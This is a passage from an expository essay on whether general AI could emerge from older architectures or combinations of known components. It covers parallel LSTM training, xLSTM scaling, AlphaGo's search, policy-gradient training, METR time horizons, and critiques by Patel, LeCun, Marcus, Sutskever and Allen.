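Each correction depends on the one before it, but they don't have to be computed one at a time, because each step is a straight-line formula and two such formulas always combine into one. In the first round, the second step turns δ₁ into δ₁ + 0.5, and the third turns δ₂ into 0.5δ₂ + 0.125. Together they turn δ₁ into 0.5δ₁ + 0.375. In a long text, separate processors can combine neighbouring pairs of steps at the same time, then combine the results, and so on, which is called a parallel scan. The original network doesn't allow this, because combining two squaring steps gives a fourth power, and the formula keeps growing as more steps are combined.

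Each round of combining doubles the stretch of text covered, so 2,048 tokens need 11 rounds. Danieli and colleagues found that three Newton corrections were enough, both in new networks and in trained ones. At 11 rounds per correction, that is about 33 rounds instead of 2,048 consecutive steps. Passing the error signal back takes only one scan because its formulas are already linear. Their fastest version ran up to 665 times as fast as a simple step-by-step program.

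Some recurrent networks will need more than three corrections. As in the toy example, each correction makes at least one more memory exact, so 2,048 corrections are always enough for 2,048 tokens, but making that many would be slower than working from left to right. Anyone who uses the method on a new design has to check how many corrections it needs.

The other difficulty is that a real memory holds many numbers, so the slope becomes a table showing how each number affects every other. With 1,000 numbers in the memory, the table has a million entries per token, and combining two tables takes about a billion multiplications. Danieli and colleagues avoided this by changing the networks so that each number in the memory depends on its own previous value and on the input, but not directly on the other numbers. This shrinks the LSTM's table to a few thousand entries and the GRU's to 1,000. Other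 layers mix the numbers afterwards.

### Seven billion parameters

Danieli and colleagues trained both variants at four sizes, alongside a transformer and Mamba2, a recent recurrent network that trains quickly because its memory update is already linear. At each size, all the designs had nearly the same number of parameters and trained on the same text, with about 20 tokens per parameter. For every design and size, they tried three learning rates and three values of weight decay, which keeps weights small. At the largest size, training the LSTM variant took about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP by the rule C ≈ 6ND. Lower perplexity is better.

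| Design | 400 million parameters | 1 billion | 2.9 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba2 | 16.49 | 12.26 | 10.13 | 8.62 |
| LSTM variant | 18.40 | 13.11 | 10.87 | 9.16 |
| GRU variant | 18.56 | 13.20 | 10.92 | 9.19 |
| Transformer | 17.00 | 12.90 | 10.97 | 9.55 |

The LSTM variant's loss starts 0.08 higher than the transformer's and ends 0.04 lower. Gundlach and colleagues instead found that the LSTM's disadvantage grew with compute.

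The variants do take longer to train. At the largest size, one training step took 715 milliseconds for the LSTM variant and 520 for the transformer, so the same chip time would have given the transformer about 38% more compute. If its loss had kept falling at the rate seen between the two largest sizes, the extra compute would have lowered its perplexity to roughly 9.3, still slightly higher than the LSTM variant's.

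The benchmark results are less clear. On the MMLU exam, the four large models scored between 23.1% and 26.6%. Random guessing among the four options would average 25%, so these scores are almost useless for comparing the models' knowledge. The transformer scored 23.12% at three sizes, which suggests that it picked nearly the same letter every time. On WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can identify what a pronoun refers to, the LSTM variant scored 57.7% and the transformer 61.5% when given five worked examples, even though the LSTM variant had better perplexity.

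The transformer may also have been a weak baseline. Its loss was 0.10 higher than Mamba2's, but in smaller tests, Badger (2026), in *Structured Recurrent Mixers for Massively Parallelized Sequence Generation*, found that a transformer was slightly more efficient to train than both Mamba2 and Badger's own new recurrent design, which has a parallel form for training. The two studies used different data and settings, so one doesn't refute the other, but a lead of 0.04 over one transformer could easily disappear with a better-tuned one.

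Mishra and colleagues found a similar reversal in a separate experiment. They put several kinds of recurrent layer into a modern design and trained each version on 100 billion tokens. With 410 million parameters, the GRU did worse than the transformer, with a perplexity of 25.80 on Wikipedia text against 23.32. In a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters, about a billion of them active on each token, the GRU did slightly better, with 14.80 against 14.94. All the designs used the same learning rate, which may have suited some better than others.

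The older kinds of recurrent network also have a serious weakness that perplexity doesn't reveal. On tests of recalling facts from earlier in a real document, they scored about 20 points below Mamba2 and a similar recent design, which both scored below transformers. Mishra and colleagues attribute this to the size of the memory. A GRU has to compress everything it has read into one fixed-length list of numbers, whereas a transformer keeps a record for every earlier token. Doubling the length of the GRU's list quadruples the number of weights connecting the memory to itself, so enlarging it soon becomes impractical.

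M²RNN, a recurrent network built to test this explanation, stores its memory as a table of numbers instead of a list. It kept the nonlinear update of the older networks, and its perplexity at the larger size was 13.80, a full point better than the GRU's. So the GRU probably did worse because of its small memory, not its nonlinear update. But M²RNN still has to process text one token at a time.

### The xLSTM scaling study

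The largest runs used a design called xLSTM. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared 380 xLSTM models with 292 transformers, with 80 million to 7 billion parameters. The smallest run took 2.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and the largest took 8.5 × 10²², about 15 times as much as the largest LSTM variant in ParaRNN. xLSTM had a lower loss than the transformers at every compute budget in that range.

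Much of the advantage comes from the amount of compute attention needs. The main comparison used texts of 8,192 tokens, a length at which attention takes a lot of compute, while xLSTM's compute grows only in proportion to the text's length. The usual rule C ≈ 6ND leaves attention out, so Beck and colleagues counted the operations in detail. Because xLSTM needs less compute than a transformer of the same size, it can have more parameters for the same total compute. Among the best models at each compute level, xLSTMs and transformers of the same size had about the same loss, so the recurrent design seems to save arithmetic without learning more per parameter.

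Three of the five researchers work at NXAI, a company that develops xLSTM. One of them is Sepp Hochreiter, who co-invented the LSTM. The study measured only loss, not retrieval or reasoning. The comparison model was a standard transformer of the 2023 Llama 2 type, without mixture-of-experts.

A bigger problem for the claim about old architectures is that this xLSTM lacks much of the original LSTM's design. The version in the study uses only mLSTM cells. Their memory is a matrix with a linear update, so a parallel method can train them without Newton's corrections. They keep the gates and fixed-size memory, but they update that memory more like Mamba2 than like the 1997 LSTM.

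### Other ways to train in parallel

Several groups published alternatives in 2026 but tested them only on small tasks. In *Parallel Recursive LSTM*, Gaudreault and Mao (2026) combine neighbouring tokens in pairs, then pairs of pairs, using a gated cell similar to the LSTM's. This reduces the number of consecutive stages to about the logarithm of the text's length. It also changes what the network computes, because an ordinary LSTM takes in words one after another. The cell has 14 weight matrices instead of the usual four. They trained the network on 15 artificial tasks with sequences of up to 40 symbols and tested it on sequences of up to 500. It solved six tasks, compared with five for the ordinary LSTM and two for a transformer. They didn't try it on natural language.

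*Pretraining Recurrent Networks without Recurrence* (2026) trains a recurrent network on memories produced by a transformer. The transformer reads each passage and learns to produce a compact memory that is good enough to predict what comes next. The recurrent network then learns to get from each memory to the next, and it can learn each of these steps separately. On children's stories and on drawings fed in pixel by pixel, this generally worked better than sending the error signal back through every step.

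Small errors build up when the recurrent network has to rely on its own memories, so it needs a final stage of step-by-step training. The method also fails on ordinary stacks of LSTM or GRU layers, whose memories don't fit the form that the transformer teacher produces. Since the recurrent network gets its memories from a transformer, the method's success isn't evidence that people could have done without one.

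Newton's method also applies to newer designs. *ParaTTT* (2026) uses the same pattern of guessing and then refining in parallel for layers whose memory is a small neural network that keeps learning as it processes input.

### When a renovated design stops being old

The worse scaling of the plain LSTM and the good results of its descendants come from very different networks.

| | LSTM of Gundlach and colleagues | LSTM variant of Danieli and colleagues |
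|---|---|---|
| Recurrent layers | 1 | 32 at the largest size |
| Memory | Each number can affect all the others | Each number directly affects only itself |
| Surrounding design | Good practice from just before 2017 | Transformer backbone with convolution and gating |
| Length of training texts | 128 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
| Largest run | About 10¹⁷ FLOP | About 6 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| Basis of comparison | Compute needed for the same loss | Loss with similar parameters and the same text |

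Danieli and colleagues built the newer network by replacing the attention in a modern transformer with the simplified LSTM. They kept the perceptron layers that alternate with attention, and added a short convolution and a gate from Mamba. If the cells are as wide as the rest of the model, the connections from the memory back to itself have about 20,000 weights per layer, which add up to about 0.01% of the network's 6.8 billion parameters. A conventional LSTM of that width would have 67 million such weights per layer.

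The surrounding design therefore probably accounts for much of the performance. The experiment by Mishra and colleagues also supports this. They also put the simplest kind of recurrent network, which dates from 1990 and has no gates, into their modern design. At the larger size, it reached a perplexity of 17.65, which is clearly worse than the transformer's 14.94 but respectable for a network that researchers had long ago given up on for this purpose.

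These results are compatible. A single-layer LSTM can scale badly while a deep stack of simplified LSTM cells, surrounded by modern layers, scales about as well as a transformer. Without a series of models in between, it isn't clear which change improved the scaling, or whether the original cell would do just as well in the same deep stack. To find out, someone would have to start from the plain LSTM and add depth, perceptron layers, convolution and the simplified memory one at a time, with enough compute at each stage to see whether the slope of the loss curve changes.

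Whether the result counts as an old architecture depends on how strictly "older" is read. The parallel method shouldn't disqualify it. Once the corrections have settled, Newton's method gives the same memories as working from left to right, so it affects only the speed of training. The simplified memory and the added layers matter more because they change what the network computes. The strict reading excludes the LSTM variant because some of its wiring is newer than 2017. The loosest reading includes it, but also includes the transformer.

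If the scaling exponent determines whether a modified LSTM is still an LSTM, then additions that gave it a transformer's exponent made it a new architecture, and its success is no longer evidence for the old one. If the additions did not change the exponent, the model is still an LSTM, but it should eventually fall behind transformers as the plain LSTM does. Runs with up to seven billion parameters show no sign of that.

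It may be more useful to ask what a researcher in 2016 would have lacked if given today's chips and text. Gates, convolution, shortcut connections and Adam all existed by then. Newton's method is centuries old, and computer scientists had described the parallel scan by 1986. The researcher would have lacked the transformer's alternating layers, the particular gate and convolution that came with Mamba, and the idea of cutting the links between memory values, which Danieli and colleagues trace to a 2018 design meant to speed up LSTMs. None of these looks like a deep discovery, and a team able to run thousands of experiments might have found them fairly quickly. But the team would have had to look for them, because a larger 2016 LSTM would not have included them.

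## Combining known learning components

Most people who think current methods are enough expect general intelligence to come from a system with several parts rather than from one large network. Such a system might combine a transformer trained on text, further training with rewards, and ordinary software that gives the model tools and a memory. Each part has a fairly long history, so the claim is about what they can do together.

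In 2016 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano called this possibility "prosaic" AI. A prosaic system would replicate human behaviour without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works, though its builders would still learn a lot about designing and training large models. Christiano put the chance of reaching general intelligence this way at more than 10%, and thought reinforcement learning was the most likely training method. His main reason was a track record like the one Sutton later described in *The Bitter Lesson*. He also guessed that someone asked in 1990 how such a machine might work could already have given the same family of methods a 10% to 20% chance.

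This definition includes the transformer, which came out a year later, because its designers changed how networks process text without proposing a new theory of intelligence. So prosaic AI is a broader idea than AI built from older architectures, and almost as hard to refute as the claim that any recombination of known parts counts as old. But the prosaic route would have failed if general intelligence turned out to need some new understanding of how brains form concepts. Christiano has become much more confident that progress will be fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that he now expects very rapid progress very soon and wants a pause until alignment and security are better.

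### Search and learning in AlphaGo

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016, was an early success for this kind of combination. David Silver and colleagues built it from convolutional networks, reinforcement learning and a form of tree search that Go programs had used since 2006.

A policy network assigns a probability to each legal move in a board position. It first learned to imitate strong human players, then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself. A second network, the value network, estimates who will win from a given position. It learned from the results of games the program played against itself.

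Neither network looks ahead, so the tree search does that. A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves, and looking just four moves ahead would mean checking almost four billion sequences. The search therefore has to choose which moves to explore. At each position it follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c · P / (1 + N)

Q is the average result of exploring the move so far, P is the move's probability from the policy network, N is the number of times the search has visited the move, and c sets the weight of the second term. Suppose c is 1. Move A has a policy probability of 0.6, nine visits and an average result of 0.50, so it scores 0.56. Move B has a policy probability of 0.3, two visits and an average result of 0.52, so it scores 0.62. The search explores B next, even though the policy network prefers A.

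When the search reaches a new position, the value network and a quick simulated game estimate the outcome, and the program uses that estimate to update Q for every move that led there. After many rounds, the program plays the move it has explored most.

Silver and colleagues reported that AlphaGo's networks without search played about as well as the best earlier programs, which simulated thousands of random games. With search added, AlphaGo won 99.8% of its games against other Go programs. A large part of its strength therefore came from combining existing components.

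A later version, AlphaZero, did not use the human games. According to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on the news site Transformer, it started with no special training and beat specialized programs at several games. But AlphaZero had the rules of each game, so its search could compute exactly what position would follow a move. It also had a clear result for every finished game. Tasks in an office or a kitchen have no perfect simulator and no clear final score.

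### A training step in a reasoning model

Reasoning models combine similar ingredients for problems in language, mathematics and code. A transformer trained on text plays the part of AlphaGo's policy network, and an automatic check of the answer takes the place of the result of the game. The learning rule is a policy gradient, which Ronald Williams described in 1992:

θ ← θ + η · A · ∂ log π / ∂θ

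Here π is the probability the model gave to the attempt it produced. A, the advantage, is the attempt's reward minus the average reward. The sign is plus because the goal is now to raise the reward instead of lowering a loss.

Suppose a model can use two methods on a problem and picks the right one 20% of the time. We can represent this probability by z, the logarithm of the odds, which is ln(0.2/0.8) or −1.39. The model makes ten attempts and succeeds in two. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so the average reward is 0.2. Subtracting this average from each reward gives an advantage of 0.8 for each success and −0.2 for each failure.

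A small rise in z increases the log-probability of the right method at a rate of 0.8 and decreases that of the wrong method at a rate of 0.2. The attempts then contribute:

- 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 for each success
- (−0.2) × (−0.2) = 0.04 for each failure

The average over the ten attempts is 0.16. With a learning rate of 1, which would be far too high for a real network, z rises to −1.23, which raises the chance of picking the right method from 20% to 22.7%. If later attempts succeed as often as the odds predict, seven such steps raise that chance above 50%.

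A real model has billions of weights instead of one z, and an attempt can be thousands of tokens long. The reward applies to the whole attempt, so every token in a successful solution becomes more likely, including any pointless detours. Training needs many attempts to separate the useful steps from the rest. GRPO, a popular method, compares attempts at the same problem much as this example does. According to *The data black hole at the center of AI* (Patel, 2026), the model makes hundreds to thousands of attempts per task.

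If all the attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. If it succeeds once in a thousand tries, ten attempts have a 1% chance of including a success, and a thousand have a 63% chance. If it succeeds once in a million tries, it will almost certainly learn nothing even from a thousand attempts. A random network would practically never write a correct proof, but a transformer trained on a lot of mathematics sometimes will, which is why an idea from 1992 became so useful once pretraining had improved.

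Transformer credits this kind of training with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use, but notes that most of what the models know still comes from human data. It is still partly unclear whether the rewards create new abilities or mostly make existing ones reliable. In practice the difference can be small, since a model that goes from solving a problem once in a thousand tries to nearly every time has gained something users would call an ability.

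### Tools, memory and the software around the model

A language model on its own only produces text. To use a tool, it writes a command in an agreed format. An ordinary program, which developers call a harness, runs the command and adds the result to the text the model reads next. This lets the model do exact arithmetic, search documents or test its own code.

The harness also has to manage memory, because a transformer can read only a limited length of text at once and long tasks exceed that length. The harness may drop old material, replace it with a summary, or let the model save notes in a file and read them later. If it drops something the model still needs, the model can repeat an experiment or forget a rule it had worked out.

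GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September 2026, scored very differently on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark depending on the harness, the software used to run it. ARC-AGI-3 tests how efficiently a system learns new skills in unfamiliar, abstract environments. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, the same model scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own way of managing context. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement uses the higher score to claim that the model saturates the benchmark.

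The standard figure is better for comparing models from different companies, because rivals can't use OpenAI's harness. The higher figure is also relevant to the combination claim, which is about complete systems. Someone who had tested only the standard set-up might have concluded that transformers lack the ability to explore new worlds, when the system mostly needed better handling of what it had already seen.

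The result is still limited evidence of general intelligence. Astra learned the benchmark's environments efficiently, taking 51.7% fewer actions per level than people did on average. But the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, pointed out that these environments are closed and deterministic and don't capture the open-ended complexity of the real world. OpenAI's engineers also designed part of Astra's process for choosing what to write down and what to forget, which a person might work out unaided. It is unclear how much of that process the model could have worked out alone.

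### Measuring what the systems can do

METR tries to measure AI progress on a scale that is meaningful outside a benchmark. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI agent's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the agent should complete with a given probability. A 50% horizon of two hours means that the agent should complete about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours, not that the agent works for two hours.

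To calculate it, METR times people on a range of tasks and runs each model about eight times on each one, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. It then fits a curve that relates success to the logarithm of the human time. We can write the curve as

log-odds of success = β · ln(h/t)

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and β says how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1 and h is 40 hours, the agent should succeed 80% of the time on tasks of 10 hours, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about 24 minutes. An impressive 50% horizon can therefore go with much shorter horizons for work that has to be right.

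The horizons have grown quickly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that OpenAI's o3 model had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes and that the frontier had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In January, she had predicted 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March she thought that was much too low. In November, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relayed a press report that models including GPT-6 Astra had reached about a work week, with a doubling every 3.6 months. Growth from 12 hours to 40 between February and September would be a doubling about every four months, which is reasonably close to the reported rate.

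Each figure is only a rough estimate. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the suite had few very long tasks and that METR often had to guess how long people would need for them. But noise may matter more than the exact choice of tasks. When METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a revised suite, most of the new figures fell within the old intervals.

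The choice of field is a more serious limit. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR acknowledges that all the original tasks were in software or research, and that AI abilities vary greatly between kinds of task. METR therefore added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones in its update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

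Internal company figures also suggest that benchmarks overstate the systems' abilities. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that from March to October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These estimates imply a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours on OpenAI's own research, less than a tenth of the work-week horizon on METR's suite. This ratio is rough because the methods differ.

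Task length explains only part of the difficulty. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) argues that benchmarks favor clear-cut tasks that a machine can grade, and that the gap between these tasks and messier real work is growing. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on METR's chart predicted. Still, success on the longer research tasks nearly tripled in seven months, which is evidence that these methods are still improving.

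### What a transformer can't do by itself

Some critics say that current methods cannot produce general intelligence, and others say that they could, but only with an absurd amount of compute. Adding a component to these methods sometimes addresses both objections.

Steve Byrnes combined the two arguments in 2020, shortly after GPT-3 came out, and stressed that he had very low confidence in the result. He gave tree search as an example. A recurrent network could in principle learn the kind of search that DeepMind's engineers programmed into AlphaZero, but it would have to imitate a step-by-step computer using operations designed for something else, and then use that imitation to run the search. Byrnes guessed that this might be a million times less efficient than ordinary code. He pointed out that engineers could avoid the inefficiency by attaching a real search program to the network, so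 his example supports combining components.

Byrnes's larger worry was about how people understand things. He thinks the brain searches through generative models, which are candidate explanations that predict what we should observe. Someone looking for a camouflaged animal may stare for a minute before suddenly seeing it, when the search finds an explanation that fits. Byrnes suspected that a transformer could learn to imitate this process, but only within the range of its training data.

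He expected transformers to be limited by their fixed number of layers, which would prevent them from thinking longer about harder problems. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so it does 96 processing steps for each token. A reasoning model of the same depth that writes 10,000 tokens of working, and reads each one back as input, goes through 960,000 layer steps in sequence. The working has to be put into written words, which may lose a lot of information. But the amount of thinking is no longer fixed, and the progress of reasoning models on hard mathematics has made this the weakest of his objections.

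Another was that transformers would need far too many examples to form a new concept and keep it. Byrnes granted that a model can adapt quickly to its prompt, because its internal activations change as it processes the text. He doubted that it could turn one good explanation into a lasting change in its weights, or get more than a couple of steps beyond the concepts people already use. Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3 is impressive, but it shows the quick kind of learning that Byrnes had already accepted. OpenAI says Astra has also helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, which counts against a very tight limit on new ideas. But a deployed language model's weights normally stay frozen, so what it works out in one session is lost unless the harness or a later training run saves it.

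In 2023 Byrnes added a note to the post in which he told readers not to assume he still agreed with most of it. But in essays from 2025 he still expected the most powerful AI to come from a different, more brain-like kind of algorithm than language models.

### The gap in sample efficiency

In a 2026 essay, Patel quantifies the complaint about examples. A person who hears or reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in roughly 200 million tokens by adulthood. Patel says that frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, and he describes the gap as close to a millionfold. The gap is 50,000-fold at 10 trillion tokens and a millionfold at 200 trillion. He also compares driving, which a teenager can learn in about 20 hours. He estimates that self-driving cars have needed at least a thousand times more data than a teenager, even if the teenager's previous 16 years of experience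 count as training.

People often reply that evolution did the pretraining. Patel answers that the genome is too small to store a trained network, since it holds about three gigabytes and a frontier model's weights take up terabytes, though evolution may have found good learning rules. His stronger answer is that an educated adult can pick up a new programming language without a hundred professors, while a pretrained model still needs huge numbers of examples to add a skill.

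Another reply is that people also see, hear and touch. Patel estimates that counting this sensory input raises the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. Models trained on 10 to 100 trillion tokens would then use 100 to 10,000 times as much data as a person, a smaller gap than before. Patel points out that people who are blind or deaf are just as generally intelligent with much less of this input. The number of sensory tokens therefore probably doesn't explain the difference, although a blind person still gets a great deal of information from touch and from acting on things.

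Bigger models need less data to reach the same loss, so perhaps a model the size of a brain would learn like one. Patel argues that current scaling laws rule this out. The law that the Chinchilla researchers fitted has separate terms for the number of parameters N and the amount of data D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

When a developer splits compute in the best way, a small percentage increase in N helps exactly as much as the same percentage increase in D. That makes the parameter term β/α times as large as the data term. Now imagine infinitely many parameters. The parameter term vanishes, and the data term can grow to fill the whole excess loss. The data needed then falls by a factor of

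(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With the fitted exponents α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, this comes to about 8.5, which Patel rounds to 10. If these curves hold that far, no increase in size could make up a gap of thousands or more.

The limit is less strict for a model that is small for the amount of data it has seen. If the parameter term were twice the data term, making the model infinitely large would cut the data it needs about 50-fold. This may explain some of the gap in driving, where the network has to fit on a computer inside the car. People also choose what to look at and get feedback on their own mistakes, while a language model in pretraining reads whatever text it is given. Reinforcement learning gives the model some of that feedback, but it can take a great many attempts, as the training step shows.

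The gap is real, and a larger transformer alone probably won't close it. For many jobs, the objection is about how much data training needs, and Patel himself explains why that may be acceptable: a company can use a huge amount of data to teach a model accounting once, then use what it learned in billions of sessions. He accepts that many common tasks can be brought within the training data, but bets that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than now, largely because AI will make them more useful.

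The complaint becomes about ability when the data doesn't exist and nobody can generate it. Forethought describes a version of this problem in AI research itself. Today's models learned about the transformer from millions of tutorials, discussions and pieces of code. An AI that invents a replacement will start with none of that material and may be worse at using its invention than it was at using the transformer. Forethought calls this a "paradigm tax" and expects it to slow progress without stopping it, since AIs could write practice material or improve their own learning.

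It also argues that AI systems could discover a learning algorithm as efficient as the human one. A network trained on chess plays Go badly, but AlphaZero's learning algorithm can be used to master both games, so an algorithm found inside a data centre might work well elsewhere. AI built from known components would then have found the missing idea, but general intelligence would still have required that idea. Outsiders have difficulty checking the evidence that AI is already speeding up this kind of research. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

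### LeCun's predictive world models

Yann LeCun has said that scaling language models won't be enough to reach human-level AI. He thinks a machine needs a model of how the world changes, including in response to the machine's own actions. The rules of Go gave AlphaGo such a model, but LeCun wants machines to learn one by watching and acting.

His proposed method is called JEPA, for Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture. Take a video with part of it hidden. One network turns the visible part into a list of numbers, and another does the same for the hidden part. A third tries to predict the second list from the first. Because training compares these lists and not the pixels, the system doesn't have to predict how every leaf on a tree will move. It can keep what is useful and ignore the rest. (Training also needs a safeguard, because two networks that gave the same list for every video would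 make prediction perfect and useless.)

Once a model can predict the result of an action, the machine can compare several actions before choosing one. Transformer describes a robot using V-JEPA 2, a version of this system from Meta, that moved objects on command without having seen them before. For now this works only on fairly short, specific tasks.

Some evidence suggests that predicting text or moves doesn't reliably produce a good world model. The Othello network did form an internal representation of its board. In a later experiment, however, transformers trained to give driving directions in New York City did so almost perfectly, but the map implied by their internal representations included impossible routes. Such a model could do well until a closed road required a detour.

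LeCun's objection holds up best in the physical world. Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles, but the systems that drive them don't come from language models. On computers, the objection looks weaker than it did. OpenAI reports that Astra completes 72.6% of OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of work with ordinary programs, where each click changes what happens next. World models are also at an early stage. Oliver Cameron, the head of a start-up that makes them, compared current general-purpose ones to GPT-2. Suitable training data, such as first-person video of everyday tasks, is harder to get than text.

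LeCun may not be arguing against combining known components. JEPA uses neural networks and gradient descent, and V-JEPA 2 uses transformers. He mainly changes what the network has to predict. If his approach worked, it would not support the strict claim about older architectures, but Christiano might still call the result prosaic.

### Marcus and unreliable networks

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that neural networks are unreliable because they learn from examples without learning the rules behind them. They can do well on familiar cases and then fail on a slight variation. He wants hybrid systems that combine networks with symbolic components, meaning explicit rules, facts and variables that a program can manipulate exactly.

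Reliability is still a problem. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November 2026, answered 62.5% of questions about real spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five independent attempts at each. If every question were equally hard, that would mean about 91% accuracy on a single attempt. More likely, the model nearly always gets some questions right and is erratic on others. An employer who can't tell which is which still has to check every answer.

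But reliability has been improving, and the growth in time horizons may mostly reflect this improvement. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth mainly to greater reliability and better recovery from mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. Recovery matters a great deal in long tasks. An agent that makes an error in 1% of its steps would finish a 200-step task without an error only 13% of the time, but it can succeed much more often if it notices and fixes most of its errors.

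Marcus's preferred remedy, combining networks with symbolic systems, has also been partly adopted. A language model that writes and runs a program is such a hybrid. So was AlphaGo, whose makers built in the tree search by hand, as Marcus pointed out in 2018. These examples support him against anyone who expected a single network to do everything. They are little evidence against the case for combining known components, since symbolic programs are among the oldest components in AI. His criticism still applies where the two parts meet, because the network chooses what to calculate and can choose the wrong thing, even if the calculation itself is perfect.

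Some researchers want symbols to do more than this. Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist, compares a language model to a very dense net that always has small holes in it. His company, Unreasonable Labs, combines language models with a changeable graph of concepts, hoping to produce ideas that a fixed network couldn't. In an early demonstration, its system suggested a layered lattice like a butterfly's wing for a sheet that had to be strong, flexible and light. Journalists at Transformer then gave the problem to Claude Opus 4.8 and got a similar answer. Scientists had published work on such lattices for decades, so the example doesn't show that either system can go beyond known ideas, or that the graph was needed.

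### Sutskever's return to research

Ilya Sutskever's doubts carry some weight because he used to be closely identified with scaling. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. Now, he said, it was "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He expected another hundredfold increase in scale to make a difference, but not to transform what AI can do.

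His central complaint was that models generalize much worse than people. They score very well on tests but disappoint in practical use, and he suspected that reinforcement learning might be part of the cause. If companies build training tasks that resemble the tests, scores will rise faster than general ability. He also noted that reinforcement learning uses a lot of compute for a small amount of learning. In the worked example, where the model succeeds a fifth of the time, the verdict on an attempt carries about 0.7 bits of information, even if the attempt was thousands of tokens long.

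METR's November results fit this complaint well, since the models did worst where nobody can check an answer automatically. The difference between METR's work-week horizon and the few hours that OpenAI's own research suggests also fits. The best reply is that the range of what can be checked keeps growing. Trainers can pay experts to write marking schemes for essays or legal documents, and can use another model to apply them. This has already extended reinforcement learning beyond mathematics and code, although every new skill needs a lot of expert work. It is much less clear how to mark the choice of a research direction, since it may take years to find out whether the choice was good.

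Sutskever said that his company, Safe Superintelligence, was working on what is missing, but he wouldn't say what it was, so his view is hard to test. The systems of late 2026 can do far more than those he was talking about, but OpenAI credits Astra to years of research as well as to large bets on pretraining and reinforcement learning. Outsiders don't know how much compute went into Astra or which of its methods were new, so they can't tell whether scaling did more than he expected or whether the research he called for had already begun to produce results.

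Other insiders are also divided. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thinks there is a roughly 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, to study new architectures. A company might do that because it thinks the transformer can't reach general intelligence, or only because a better design would save it billions of dollars in developing it.

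## Whether the brain is too complex for this route

Hassabis thinks one or two big ideas may be missing. A more pessimistic view is that the brain has so many separate mechanisms that no short list of ideas could cover them, and researchers will have to work through them one at a time.

### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued for this view in October 2011. They were answering the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected machines to overtake human intelligence by 2045. Their argument has roughly four steps:

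1. Human intelligence rests on a large number of specialized mechanisms in the brain.
2. Builders need a deep scientific understanding of those mechanisms before they can write software that does the same work.
3. Understanding gets harder as it advances, because each discovery reveals more that needs explaining.
4. Machines therefore won't match people by 2045.

Allen and Greaves called this growing difficulty the complexity brake. In a passage reprinted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they wrote that the closer we look at the brain, the more neural variation we find. They also thought science moves irregularly, with long stretches of laboratory work between unpredictable breakthroughs, according to extracts in *Existential risk from AI*.

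In *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015), AI Impacts found too little support in Allen's article to judge its claims about speed. Progress may be slow and the distance long, but without some measure of both, nobody can say whether general intelligence will take until 2045 or 2145. The argument's four steps also imply only that general intelligence will arrive later if understanding keeps getting harder, not that it is impossible.

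Learning systems cast doubt on the second step, that builders must understand what they build. GPT-3's programmers didn't write rules for grammar or translation, and they couldn't have explained how the network's weights produce grammatical sentences or translate text. In the Othello experiment, researchers found the network's record of the board only after training had produced it.

Within days of the article, Cannon (2011) made the general point in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, but about brain scanning, which he thought would let people simulate a brain they didn't understand. Allen and Greaves had a good answer to that. A scan shows the parts, but whoever writes the simulation also has to know how the parts behave, just as a diagram of a bird's anatomy doesn't explain how the bird flies. Their answer is much weaker against a trained network, because training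 adjusts the parts until the whole performs well.

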